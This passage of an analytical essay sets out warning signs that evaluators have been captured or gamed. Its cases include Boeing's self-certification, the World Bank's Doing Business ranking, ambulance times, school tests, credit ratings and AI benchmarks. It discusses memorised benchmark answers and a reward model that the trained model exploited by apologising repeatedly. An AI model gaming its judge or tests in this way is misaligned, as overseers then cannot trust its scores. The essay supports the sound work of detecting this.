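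Detecting a narrowing scope takes at least two rounds of evaluation. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 can serve as a baseline, although critics already consider them narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. One of the four, Apollo Research, has promised, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, to list the questions it could not assess. If the same questions remain on that list after several rounds, or if Apollo stops asking them, outsiders will have reason to ask why. An evaluator may also drop a question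 because it has answered it, so the record should give the reason for each removal.

Softened drafts are harder to interpret. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood Research changed the emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after hearing from OpenAI. Even a sound evaluator's drafts will tend to soften after a company reviews them, because the company has much more reason to point out errors that hurt it than errors that help it. Milder wording is a stronger warning sign when the company supplied no new evidence. A person outside the team could count such changes in each report and see whether the number rises.

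Metric fixation leaves different traces. Muller describes "goal displacement", in which people judged by a few measures focus on those and neglect goals that nobody measures. Suppose an AI testing institute publishes one safety score for each model and also interviews the developer's staff about how they handle incidents. If the interviews do not affect the score, the institute will probably cut them first when time is short. Its written verdicts may then merely restate the score. One way to detect this is to count how often the evaluator reaches a conclusion that the score alone would not support. An evaluator that never does so over dozens of reports is not exercising much judgement.

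Muller also argues, without giving figures, that organisations preoccupied with metrics drive out the staff with the most initiative, who resent spending their days filling in boxes. If he is right, able people may leave a metric-fixated evaluator without being punished, so a run of departures does not by itself suggest capture.

The number of objections can fall because the work has improved or because staff have learned that objecting is useless or dangerous. A log of objections doesn't show which, but it can help to ask staff in an anonymous survey whether they have felt pressure and whether they would report it.

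### The Boeing employees who certified aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers approve parts of a design on its behalf. While the FAA was certifying the 737 MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 people in this programme, and the FAA office that supervised them had about 45 staff. The approvers, known as authorised representatives, were supposed to judge designs as the FAA would, but Boeing paid them and its managers controlled their careers.

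In November 2016, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The first crash came 23 months after the survey, which left ample time to investigate.

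The US House transport committee, which obtained the survey from a whistleblower, gives examples of representatives' conduct in its final report of September 2020. In 2013, Boeing staff planned to present MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down, as an addition to an existing function. They feared that calling it new would lead to more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative agreed to the plan. In December 2015, a representative asked whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept a design that relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings from a single sensor triggered the software in both crashes.

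The representatives therefore saw the pressure first, and Boeing had survey data on it by the end of 2016. Boeing's own managers were the source of the pressure, and the public learned of the company's survey results only after both crashes. Representatives who feared retaliation had little reason to report the pressure to anyone above their managers. The FAA was poorly placed to notice it independently because it had few supervisors. The House committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts.

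Later evidence supports the survey. In August 2020, the FAA proposed fines of $1.25 million, mostly over allegations that Boeing managers in South Carolina had pressured or interfered with representatives between 2017 and 2019. The transport department's inspector general concluded in February 2021 that the programme's structure did not ensure that representatives were independent enough. In an FAA survey later that year, about a third of a small sample still reported pressure or obstacles to being open.

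None of this proves that pressure caused the faulty approval of MCAS. The 2016 survey covered work on many aircraft, and nobody has published the share of representatives who report undue pressure at a manufacturer known to be sound. If that share were 5%, Boeing's 39% would be alarming, but if it were 30%, the survey would be weak evidence of a problem specific to Boeing. The figure justified rechecking the representatives' approvals, starting with those where they had reported pressure.

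### The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

The World Bank's annual Doing Business report ranked about 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. The governments that competed for a better rank also owned and funded the Bank, so its staff were evaluating their employer's shareholders.

In autumn 2017, a draft of the 2018 edition of the World Bank's Doing Business report ranked China 85th, down from 78th the year before. Chinese officials had complained about their country's ranking, and the Bank was seeking a capital increase from its shareholders. The law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank hired to investigate, later found that the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, and senior staff in the office of its president, Jim Yong Kim, had pressured the report's team. Staff considered changing the method, including by adding data from Hong Kong, and then changed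 some of China's data. The report published at the end of October ranked China 78th.

Georgieva rejected the findings about her. By then she led the International Monetary Fund, whose board reviewed the matter and kept her in office, saying the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly.

The team members who changed the data knew about it at once, but several told WilmerHale that they had felt unable to challenge an instruction from the top of the Bank. The investigators also described a fear of retaliation within the team. Staff reported the irregularities internally only in June 2020, about 32 months later. The Bank suspended the report that August and published corrected ranks in December. China returned to 85th in the 2018 edition. In the 2020 edition, Azerbaijan rose from 34th to 28th and Saudi Arabia fell from 62nd to 63rd. On 16 September 2021, the Bank released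 WilmerHale's findings and permanently ended Doing Business.

There had also been a public warning in January 2018, when the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, apologised to Chile because changes in method had lowered its rank, and suggested that politics might have played a part. He soon withdrew that suggestion, saying he had seen no sign of manipulation, and left his post the same month. The Bank defended the ranking and published two more editions. Romer was concerned about Chile and may have known nothing about China, but a thorough review of recent changes at that point might have found alterations made three months earlier.

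Both cases support the claim that insiders see the problem first. They also show its main weakness: the conditions that distort an evaluator's work discourage its staff from saying so. Insiders' knowledge is an early-warning signal only if they can report it to someone outside the chain of command. At Boeing, even an anonymous survey was not enough, because its results went to the company. The FAA should have commissioned the survey and received the results directly.

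### Good and bad reasons for changing a method

Evaluators ought to improve their methods, so a change of method is not always a warning sign. A test may contain errors, or an AI model may have seen the questions during training. Treating every change as suspicious would reward evaluators for keeping bad tests.

Recalculating past ranks with a constant method can show whether a country's rank moved because its regulation changed or because the method did. Chile's rank had tended to fall under the centre-left president Michelle Bachelet and rise under her conservative rival Sebastián Piñera, which looked like political bias or a real change in regulation. In 2018, Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, recalculated the ranks with a constant method and a constant set of countries. Most of the swing disappeared, so changes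 to the method had caused that part of it. The recalculation doesn't show why those changes were made.

An evaluator can make this comparison routine by running the old and new methods side by side for at least one round. Suppose a company scores 60 under the old method one year and 72 under the new method the next. If the old method would have given it 62 in the second year, 2 of the 12 extra points come from the company and 10 from the change of method. The evaluator should publish both sets of scores for every company, so readers can see whether the change helps one company much more than the others.

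The scores do not show why the evaluator made the change, so the evaluator also needs a public, dated log. Each entry would state what changed, who proposed it, why, and whether the evaluator had already seen the results. An evaluator that announces a new threshold in March and tests the models in June has a good defence against accusations of favouring one of them. If it saw the results in June and moved the threshold in July, it may still have a good reason, but it should also publish the results under the old threshold.

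The log must cover corrections to data as well as changes of method. In China's case, staff considered new methods and then altered the data, so a log of methods alone would have missed the alteration. Such a log would also miss a change made before the results by someone who could already guess whom it would help, although the parallel scores would still show who gained. Some AI tests must keep their questions secret to stay useful, but their makers could still publish the dates and both sets of scores and give the full log to an outside body.

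Running two methods takes more work, and an evaluator short of time will be tempted to run only one. It could reduce the work by applying the old method to a random sample of cases. An evaluator acting in bad faith would probably leave awkward entries out of its log, so someone it does not control should also keep dated copies of its methods and data.

### OpenAI's dismissals

According to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, two OpenAI employees emailed executives months before the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible to release the models on time. The workers said that no extra security measures followed. OpenAI told the newspaper that it took such concerns seriously and had internal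 channels for reporting them.

The emails described a specific weakness in the evaluation before it caused harm, and the response suggests that the release date took priority over the quality of the tests. The emails are better evidence about OpenAI's testing than the dispute that drew far more attention that autumn.

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the breach. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the most detailed account. After a news site reported on 1 September that OpenAI's newest model used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning, the company began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal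 phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then at Redwood, and METR had hired him to help with the investigation. OpenAI fired the three a week after the phone searches.

OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, printed in full in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), refers to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described and denies that the company has ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI declined to go into detail because it generally keeps employment matters private. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

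The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and they say OpenAI never gave them a written explanation. Their accounts of what OpenAI told them differ:

- Korbak says he heard that the reason was the way he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.
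- Balesni says he heard that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible.
- Wang says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, she says, and she reported it at once when she opened a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem.

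Outsiders cannot settle this dispute on the public evidence. OpenAI might have dismissed these three to silence its critics, or only to stop leaks of valuable designs. The lack of written reasons counts somewhat against OpenAI, although employers often avoid giving them. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who says that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise concerns internally, but not those who disclose information to private organisations. He adds that this does not make the dismissals right.

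The best test of motive would be how OpenAI treated similar breaches by people who had not raised safety concerns. If it dismissed them as well, the leak explanation would be more credible. In April 2024, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, which he says was a harmless brainstorming document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, but his disputed case is of little help without that comparison. Twenty Democratic members of the House have asked OpenAI for some of the missing facts. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that their letter of 29 October asks what the three researchers shared, with whom, why that was a reason for dismissal, and whether the company has dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

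The dismissals are also not evidence that METR is captured. OpenAI was the company being evaluated, and METR has since hired Greenblatt, which an evaluator anxious to please OpenAI would probably have avoided. Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the affair to stop working with METR, but the two signed a new agreement in November.

Even justified dismissals can reduce what outside evaluators learn if they make other employees afraid to talk. Korbak, who is in dispute with OpenAI, says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, though this evidence is second-hand. Under the November terms that HeadTopics describes, Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches it without prior approval. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to further employees, but a nervous employee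 may still decide not to make contact.

Apollo and METR could measure this effect by each publishing how many OpenAI employees approached it unprompted each quarter, without naming them. METR could include the months before October 2026. A sharp fall after the dismissals would support Korbak's account of a chilling effect, although the approval rule could produce the same fall at Apollo. Korbak has asked for clear written rules on what staff may tell evaluators. Such rules would make the figures easier to interpret and give OpenAI a fairer basis for punishing real leaks.

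## Signals in the evaluator's published findings

An evaluator can keep its contracts secret and its staff quiet, but it must publish findings to be useful. Economists who study cheating and researchers who study school tests therefore look for warning signs in the findings. Honest measurements of many people or products vary in fairly predictable ways, and someone who alters a few of them rarely reproduces that variation. Alterations leave much the same traces whether the motive was money, friendship, fear or the wish to hit a target, so an observer can look for them without guessing the motive first or relying on an insider to speak up.

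The main drawback of relying on published findings is delay, because an evaluator must issue many of them, often hundreds, before anyone can test them. The findings also seldom show who distorted them. In the studies of ambulances and schools, the staff who recorded or handled the results worked for the organisations being judged, so those studies are mainly evidence of gaming. The credit-rating study comes closer to showing capture, because the agencies were judging outside clients.

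### Too many narrow passes

When a threshold matters, someone who wants a pass has the most to gain from changing results that just missed it. The changed results pile up on the passing side, a pattern economists call bunching.

English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of calls about life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. From 2002 the target counted heavily towards the government's "star ratings", and chief executives of services with no stars risked losing their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) contrast unaltered records, where the number of responses declines unevenly but without a break as times get longer, with altered ones, which have a spike at eight minutes and a shortage of responses between eight and nine. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the health inspectorate, found signs that staff had "corrected" late responses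 in about a third of the services.

Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, explain how the inspectorate tested for a break at eight minutes. It fitted a line to the number of calls at each response time between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes, and used the line to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00. In most of the services with a significant break, the actual number fell outside the 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain it 19 times out of 20. This method probably exaggerates the gap somewhat, because any late calls that staff had moved under eight minutes also raised the line. Estimating the trend from results further from the threshold on both sides is safer.

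Suppose a testing institute scores products out of 100 and passes those that get at least 70. The invented counts below cover all its reports with scores from 66 to just under 74.

| Score | Reports issued | Reports expected from the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 66 to under 67 | 58 | 58 |
| 67 to under 68 | 56 | 56 |
| 68 to under 69 | 54 | 54 |
| 69 to under 70 | 34 | 52 |
| 70 to under 71 | 66 | 50 |
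| 71 to under 72 | 48 | 48 |
| 72 to under 73 | 46 | 46 |
| 73 to under 74 | 44 | 44 |

An observer would go through four steps:

1. Set aside the two bands next to the pass mark and find the trend in the others. Here the count falls by two per band, which predicts 52 narrow failures and 50 narrow passes.
2. Compare the prediction with the actual counts. There are 18 too few narrow failures and 16 too many narrow passes.
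3. Work out how easily chance could produce the difference. If the 100 results in the two middle bands had followed the trend, about 49 would have been passes. The probability of getting 66 or more is less than one in 1,000.
4. Estimate the damage. About 16 of the 66 narrow passes, or one in four, look as if they should have been failures.

The counts do not show which products the 16 are, so critics could not fairly accuse the institute over any particular one, but they could ask someone else to re-measure the products that narrowly passed.

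Rounding can produce a spike without any falsification. One ambulance service had a spike at eight minutes because staff recorded many response times by hand, to the nearest minute. Its record also had spikes at all the other whole minutes, where nobody had anything to gain, so an observer can rule rounding in or out by checking for spikes there. Real effort is harder to separate from falsification. A dispatcher might give priority to a call that a crew can still reach in eight minutes. To tell this from falsification, the observer can compare the recorded times with a clock that staff cannot edit, such as a vehicle tracker. A manufacturer might repair its product and resubmit it until it just passes, and here it helps to count only first attempts.

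A bunching test also misses some kinds of gaming. After whistleblowers contacted the health service's fraud investigators, a 2006 audit found that six of England's 31 ambulance services had inaccurately recorded their response times to the most serious calls. Some had started the clock late, which shortens every time by a similar amount and may not leave a spike. Others had changed a call's urgency after the ambulance arrived, which removes late calls from the record without adding early ones. The definition of a life-threatening emergency was also loose. Bevan and Hood report that some services put fewer than 10% of their emergency calls in that category and others more than 50%.

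A spike does not prove that an improvement was false. Bevan and Hamblin cite the inspectorate's estimate that the most dramatic corrections had improved a service's performance by at most 6%, while reported performance had risen by as much as 20% since 1999. The warning also did little good where nobody acted on it. The inspectorate had identified the Wiltshire service as one of the worst offenders, but auditors later found that its control-room staff had changed the times of nearly 600 of the most urgent calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

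### Improbable patterns in Chicago's school tests

A more demanding method looks for combinations of results that honest work would almost never produce. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt used this method, combining two indicators, to look for teachers in Chicago's public schools who had tampered with their pupils' tests. They had the answers that pupils in grades three to seven gave to every question on a standard multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000.

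The first indicator is a jump in scores that does not last. If a teacher fills in correct answers, the pupils' scores rise this year and then fall back or stall the next, because the pupils have learned nothing extra. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest) and computed

score fluctuation = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class in the middle both years gets 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A class at 0.95 this year whose pupils are at 0.10 the next gets about 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71, close to the maximum of 2. Squaring gives more weight to extreme changes.

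The other indicator is how suspicious the answers look. Jacob and Levitt estimated how likely each pupil was to choose each answer, given the pupil's background and scores in other years, and then ranked the classes on four measures:

- the least likely block of identical answers that several pupils gave to consecutive questions;
- how closely the pupils' answers matched across the whole test;
- whether the answers matched far more closely on some questions than on others;
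- whether pupils got hard questions right while missing easy ones.

Neither indicator is convincing alone, because some classes have a lucky year and some pupils copy from each other. In most classes the two indicators were only slightly related, but among the classes with the most suspicious answers, the share with large score fluctuations rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt extended the slight relationship to that extreme group and used the excess over this projection as their estimate of cheating. The estimate ranged from 3.4% to 5.6% of classes a year, depending on the cut-offs they chose.

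They then tested their method on simulated data. It found no cheating when they assigned pupils at random to imaginary classes, but it missed much of the moderate cheating they simulated by altering real answer sheets. When they changed three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class, the method detected it only 4% of the time, and with six answers for half the class it detected fewer than 60% of cases. Scattering the changes through the test lowered these rates to 2% and 34%. When they simulated a gifted teacher whose pupils improved by the same six questions, mostly on the easier ones, the method wrongly flagged the class only 2% of the time.

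A simulation is only as good as its assumptions about how teachers cheat. The stronger evidence came in spring 2002, when the school system retested 117 classes a few weeks after the official test. Specially trained staff gave a different version of the test and guarded the answer sheets. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Catching Cheating Teachers*, had helped to choose the classes before anyone knew the retest results. Since next year's scores did not exist yet, they had to rely on the current year's gains and the answer patterns. The reading results, on a scale where a typical pupil gains about 15 points a year, were as follows:

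| Classes chosen for | Gain on the official test | Change on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | +28.8 | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | +16.6 | −8.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | +20.6 | +0.5 |
| Random selection (reading and maths together) | +14.5 | −2.3 |

The two comparison groups make the most obvious innocent explanations less likely. If pupils had tried less hard because the retest did not count, the randomly selected classes should have lost much more ground than they did. Classes with large gains and ordinary answers kept their gains, which suggests that the suspicious classes were not just falling back towards the average after an exceptionally good day. The contrast was weaker in maths, where the most suspicious classes lost 10.7 points and those with large gains and ordinary answers lost 3.3.

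A teacher who spends months on fractions would also make pupils' answers look alike. If that were the cause, the questions with the most similar answers should tend to test the same skill, but Jacob and Levitt found this pattern no more often in suspected classes than in others.

The retests led to investigations of 29 classes. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade in which the school system had disciplined anyone for this kind of cheating. Officials had received anonymous tips about four of the retested classes. The statistical method would not have selected any of the four, but they lost an average of 6.8 points in reading, so insiders' tips and statistical methods seem to identify partly different offenders.

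### Disagreement with a second measure

Bunching tests and pattern tests use a single set of results. An observer with two measures of the same thing can check whether they move together, especially when people are under pressure to improve only one of them.

In the early 1990s, the testing researcher Daniel Koretz and his colleagues studied a large American school district that had replaced its standard test. Average third-grade maths scores had dropped by about half a school year after the change, then climbed back within four years. The researchers gave the old test to a sample of pupils, who scored about half a school year lower on it than pupils had when the district still used it. Teachers and pupils had apparently become better at the new test and worse at the old one, with little change in how much maths the pupils knew. This can happen without cheating, so giving pupils an old test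 again can reveal gaming even when their answer sheets look normal.

Official figures for English hospitals similarly differed from what patients reported. The government wanted emergency departments to deal with patients within four hours. According to Bevan and Hood, official figures for 2002/03 showed 139 of 158 hospital trusts doing so for 90% of their patients, but only 69% of surveyed patients said they had been dealt with that quickly. In 2004/05 the official figure was 96% and the survey figure was 77%. The survey figure had risen too, so some of the improvement was probably real.

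Patients may misremember how long they waited, or they may count from when they reach the hospital, while the hospital counts from when it registers them. Either would produce a gap between patients' reports and hospital records without any gaming. A steady gap is therefore weak evidence, and an observer should look for one that widens when the stakes rise or is larger at hospitals near the target. The difference in starting times could also be gaming, since some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of meeting the target.

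The best second measure is one close to the real goal. Bevan and Hamblin recommend tracking how often ambulance crews restart a patient's heart after a cardiac arrest. If response times improve but that rate does not, someone should ask how the service got faster. Car makers faced a comparable test when researchers measured exhaust on the road as well as in the laboratory.

When a school's results differ between two tests, the cause may be the tests' content. If one test contains more geometry, for example, a school that taught more algebra would do worse on it for a legitimate reason. To check for this, researchers can compare the questions topic by topic, or give both tests to pupils whose teachers have not prepared them for either. If those pupils also find the same test harder, its difficulty explains at least part of the gap.

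### Departures from the evaluator's own model

Many evaluators use a formula or written standard and then let staff adjust the result. An observer with both the calculated and published results can see how often staff adjusted them, in which direction and for whom.

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) made this comparison for 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), investments that contributed heavily to the financial crisis of 2008. A CDO pools loans, bonds or similar assets and sells the income from them in slices. The owners of the safest slice are paid first and bear losses last, so a rating agency may give that slice the top grade, AAA, even if the pool contains fairly risky assets. The agency's model calculates how large the slice can be before its risk of default becomes too high for AAA. A larger AAA slice made a CDO easier to sell.

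A 2009 draft of Griffin and Tang's article describes how the agency handled these deals. CDO designers could use its rating software for free, so they often knew roughly what the model would allow before they asked for a rating. If the agency and the bank arranging the deal could not agree, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency.

Griffin and Tang first checked whether the agency's model was reasonable. They built a simple simulation from the agency's information about each pool, and the simulation's results had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the model's results had a correlation of only 0.49 with the sizes of the AAA slices the agency approved. On average, the approved slice was larger than the model's by 12.1% of the deal, and 84% of the adjustments were upward.

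The agency added more to deals for which the model allowed smaller AAA slices, and this pattern was more revealing than the average size of the adjustments. In the fifth of deals where these slices were smallest, the model allowed an average of 42.6% of the deal to be rated AAA, and the agency added 26.8 percentage points. In the fifth where they were largest, the model allowed 85.3% and the agency added almost nothing. Deals of very different quality therefore ended up with AAA slices of fairly similar size.

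Verdicts can depart from an evaluator's model for innocent reasons, because an experienced analyst may know something that the model leaves out. An evaluator whose verdicts never depart from its scores may be showing metric fixation. An observer can check whether the adjustments go in both directions, whether recorded facts explain them, and whether adjusted verdicts turn out better than unadjusted ones. Most of the rating agency's adjustments were upwards, and neither the manager's experience nor protections such as insurance explained them. Deals with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades, whereas they should have suffered milder ones if the analysts had known something good about them.

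Downgrades are also an agency's judgement and may partly reflect an agency correcting its earlier generosity, so defaults would be a more convincing test. *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, another study of CDO ratings, reports that AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. It also found that an agency adjusted its ratings upwards when its competitor was using more lenient assumptions. This points to competition for business as a cause, which the existence of adjustments alone could not establish.

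Griffin and Tang found that the agency also departed from its own standards. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the default standard the agency had set for AA, the next grade down. After allowing for this and for the adjustments, they concluded that the typical AAA slice had only enough protection for a BBB rating, three broad grades lower.

These departures existed when the agency issued each rating, and most of the downgrades came in 2008 and 2009. For a deal from 2005, comparing the rating with the model's results could have given about three years' warning, if someone outside the agency had those results. The agencies' emails revealed much less. The US Securities and Exchange Commission examined more than two million of them, and according to Griffin and Tang's draft, the evidence of mishandling was mainly limited to a few embarrassing messages.

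### AI benchmarks

All four methods apply to benchmarks, the standard sets of problems on which AI developers report scores. One of the most widely quoted is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. Automated tests check whether a model has solved each one. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes an audit of this benchmark that OpenAI published in February 2026. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human-level machine intelligence is impossible, so they have a reason to dwell on the flaws in benchmarks, but the audit came from OpenAI, which had reported its own models' scores on SWE-bench Verified.

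OpenAI's staff examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of the automated tests rejected correct solutions. The percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because problems the model found difficult were more likely to be faulty. The roughly 82 faulty problems are at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, since the staff did not examine the other 362. Tests that are too lenient would mostly be among those 362, because a model passes them.

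The faults also limit how high a model can score without having seen the official solutions. If all 82 problems rejected correct solutions, a model that solved every problem correctly would score about 84%. A score well above that would suggest that the model had seen the official solutions, and OpenAI found that models from several developers could reproduce some of them. The limit is rough because a model can pass a faulty test with a lucky guess.

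In another pattern test that Landgrebe and Smith mention, researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and asked models to supply it. Some commercial models could. A good student can work out the right answer but not which wrong answers an examiner chose, so success suggests that the model had seen the question in training. However, some wrong options are easy to guess, such as the fourth in a list of obvious alternatives. Testers can rule out this explanation by running the same test on newly written questions. Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies that found no method of detecting leaked questions reliable for every kind of leaked question and every kind of model.

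A divergence test requires a second benchmark whose questions the models cannot have seen. SWE-bench Pro was partly an attempt at this, since it includes problems from private commercial software. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it came out, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Prior exposure to the Verified questions may explain only part of this gap because, as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge, SWE-bench Pro's designers also made its problems longer and harder. The newer benchmark may also have faulty tests of its own.

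A fairer comparison would use new problems that the benchmark's makers write by the same method as the old ones. A model trained before either set existed cannot have memorised the answers, so similar scores on both sets would suggest that they are equally difficult. If a newer model then scores much lower on the new set, prior exposure is a likely reason. The same principle would apply to comparing scores on the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI could see with scores on those that Epoch withheld from OpenAI.

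Selective publication is harder to detect because the missing results leave no trace in the published ones. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking members of the public which of two anonymous answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best score. It counted 27 versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores raises the published figure even if all the versions are equally good.

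Singh and colleagues also found that the Arena showed proprietary models to voters more often than open ones and removed fewer of them from its rankings, so its operator had some part in the distortion. There can be good reasons for a developer to test several versions or for an operator to retire old models. To check whether a score was mostly luck, the operator could publish how many versions each developer tested and collect fresh votes on the version the developer released. If it was, the new score should be lower. The operator could also apply one public rule for showing and removing models and report any exceptions.

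An own-model test takes less work than any of these because it needs only a public, dated log of changes to the scoring rule and a list of every result the benchmark's makers excluded or rescored. Anyone could then see whether the changes mostly helped the same developer.

### Evaluators that issue few reports

A bunching test is almost useless when an evaluator has published only a few reports. English ambulance services logged huge numbers of calls, and Chicago's schools supplied more than 40,000 class-years of results, but METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in just over a year. If narrow passes and narrow failures were equally likely, at least 66 passes in 100 narrow results, as in the invented example, would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times, but at least seven passes in ten narrow results would occur about once in six times. An evaluator that issued ten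 reports a year, two of them near the pass mark, would need 50 years to produce 100 narrow results.

Pattern tests also have little power on small samples, which is why Jacob and Levitt dropped classes with fewer than ten pupils with usable data. An observer could get enough data by combining several evaluators' reports, but the results from sound evaluators might then hide those from a lenient one. Combining many years of one evaluator's work might similarly hide a recent drop in its standards.

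Divergence and own-model tests can work with a single report. If the evaluator departed once from a criterion it had announced in advance, readers would have a specific decision to examine, though they could not tell from it whether such departures usually favour the company. A second team could also repeat the most important measurement. A single disagreement might be an honest error, so the two teams would need to find its source before anyone drew conclusions about capture.

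A single report may also contain plenty of data, since an evaluation of one AI model can involve thousands of attempts at hundreds of tasks. Evaluators often throw out or rescore some attempts because of technical faults. Suppose an evaluator corrects 50 attempts and 40 of the corrections raise the model's score. If corrections were equally likely to raise or lower the score, 40 or more would raise it only about once in 80,000 times. As with softened drafts, the innocent explanation is that developers mostly report the errors that hurt them. The evaluator can test this explanation by rechecking a random sample of passes as carefully as it rechecked the failures. To let outsiders do the same, it would have to publish the result of every attempt, or give the results to someone independent if publication would reveal the tasks.

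## Signals when the evaluator is an automated judge

An automated judge can score many thousands of outputs while a company is still training a model, so there are plenty of findings to test. People can record every score, independently measure the real quality of a sample of outputs, and track how the difference between the two changes during training. They can stop the run before anyone uses the model. They can also repeat it with a different judge, whereas nobody can rerun the history of a rating agency. Because they can watch the optimisation directly, they can measure a decline in judgement while it is still small, rather than infer a possible decline from contracts or staff surveys.

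Two kinds of automated judge are common. A reward model is a neural network trained on pairs of answers, each marked with the one a person preferred, to give any new answer a single numerical score. A language-model judge reads an answer, often alongside a list of criteria called a rubric, and writes a verdict. Developers use both to pick the best of several answers, and for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Both uses favour whatever the judge scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The model being trained learned to keep apologising, until the training collapsed.

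### The gap to expect without gaming

Any imperfect judge overrates the answers it selects. Suppose a developer generates 100 answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest judge score. Suppose also that the judge's scores and true quality are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.7. The highest score will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, but the expected true quality of that answer is only 0.7 × 2.5, or about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. The other 0.75 is luck, because an answer is more likely to score highest if the judge's error happens to favour it.

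| Answers to choose from | Expected judge score of the winner | Expected true quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 0.97 |

The gap widens as the developer generates more answers, even though the judge is no worse and nobody has gamed it. The signal is therefore a true quality below the figure in the third column. A single winner is weak evidence, because its true quality varies around that figure with a standard deviation of nearly 0.8. But the average over 100 questions has a standard error of about 0.08, so an average of 1.5 would be about three standard errors below the figure and would justify a closer look at the winning answers.

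The choice of units can create a false alarm. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) analyses the same kind of selection and concludes that the real share of the gain is the square of the correlation, here 49%, whereas the table implies 70%. Both figures are right, because the paper measures the gain in raw points, and the judge's errors make its raw scores vary more than true quality does. An observer who expected 70% of a gain in raw points to be real would wrongly conclude that the judge was being gamed.

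*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) defines the signed gap as the judge's score minus true performance and warns that the gap means little unless both are on the same scale. It recommends subtracting the gap that existed before training, so that a judge that always scored 10 points too high does not appear to be getting worse. A developer should still report the two scores separately, because the same gap can open while true performance is rising, flat or falling.

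### When true quality starts to fall

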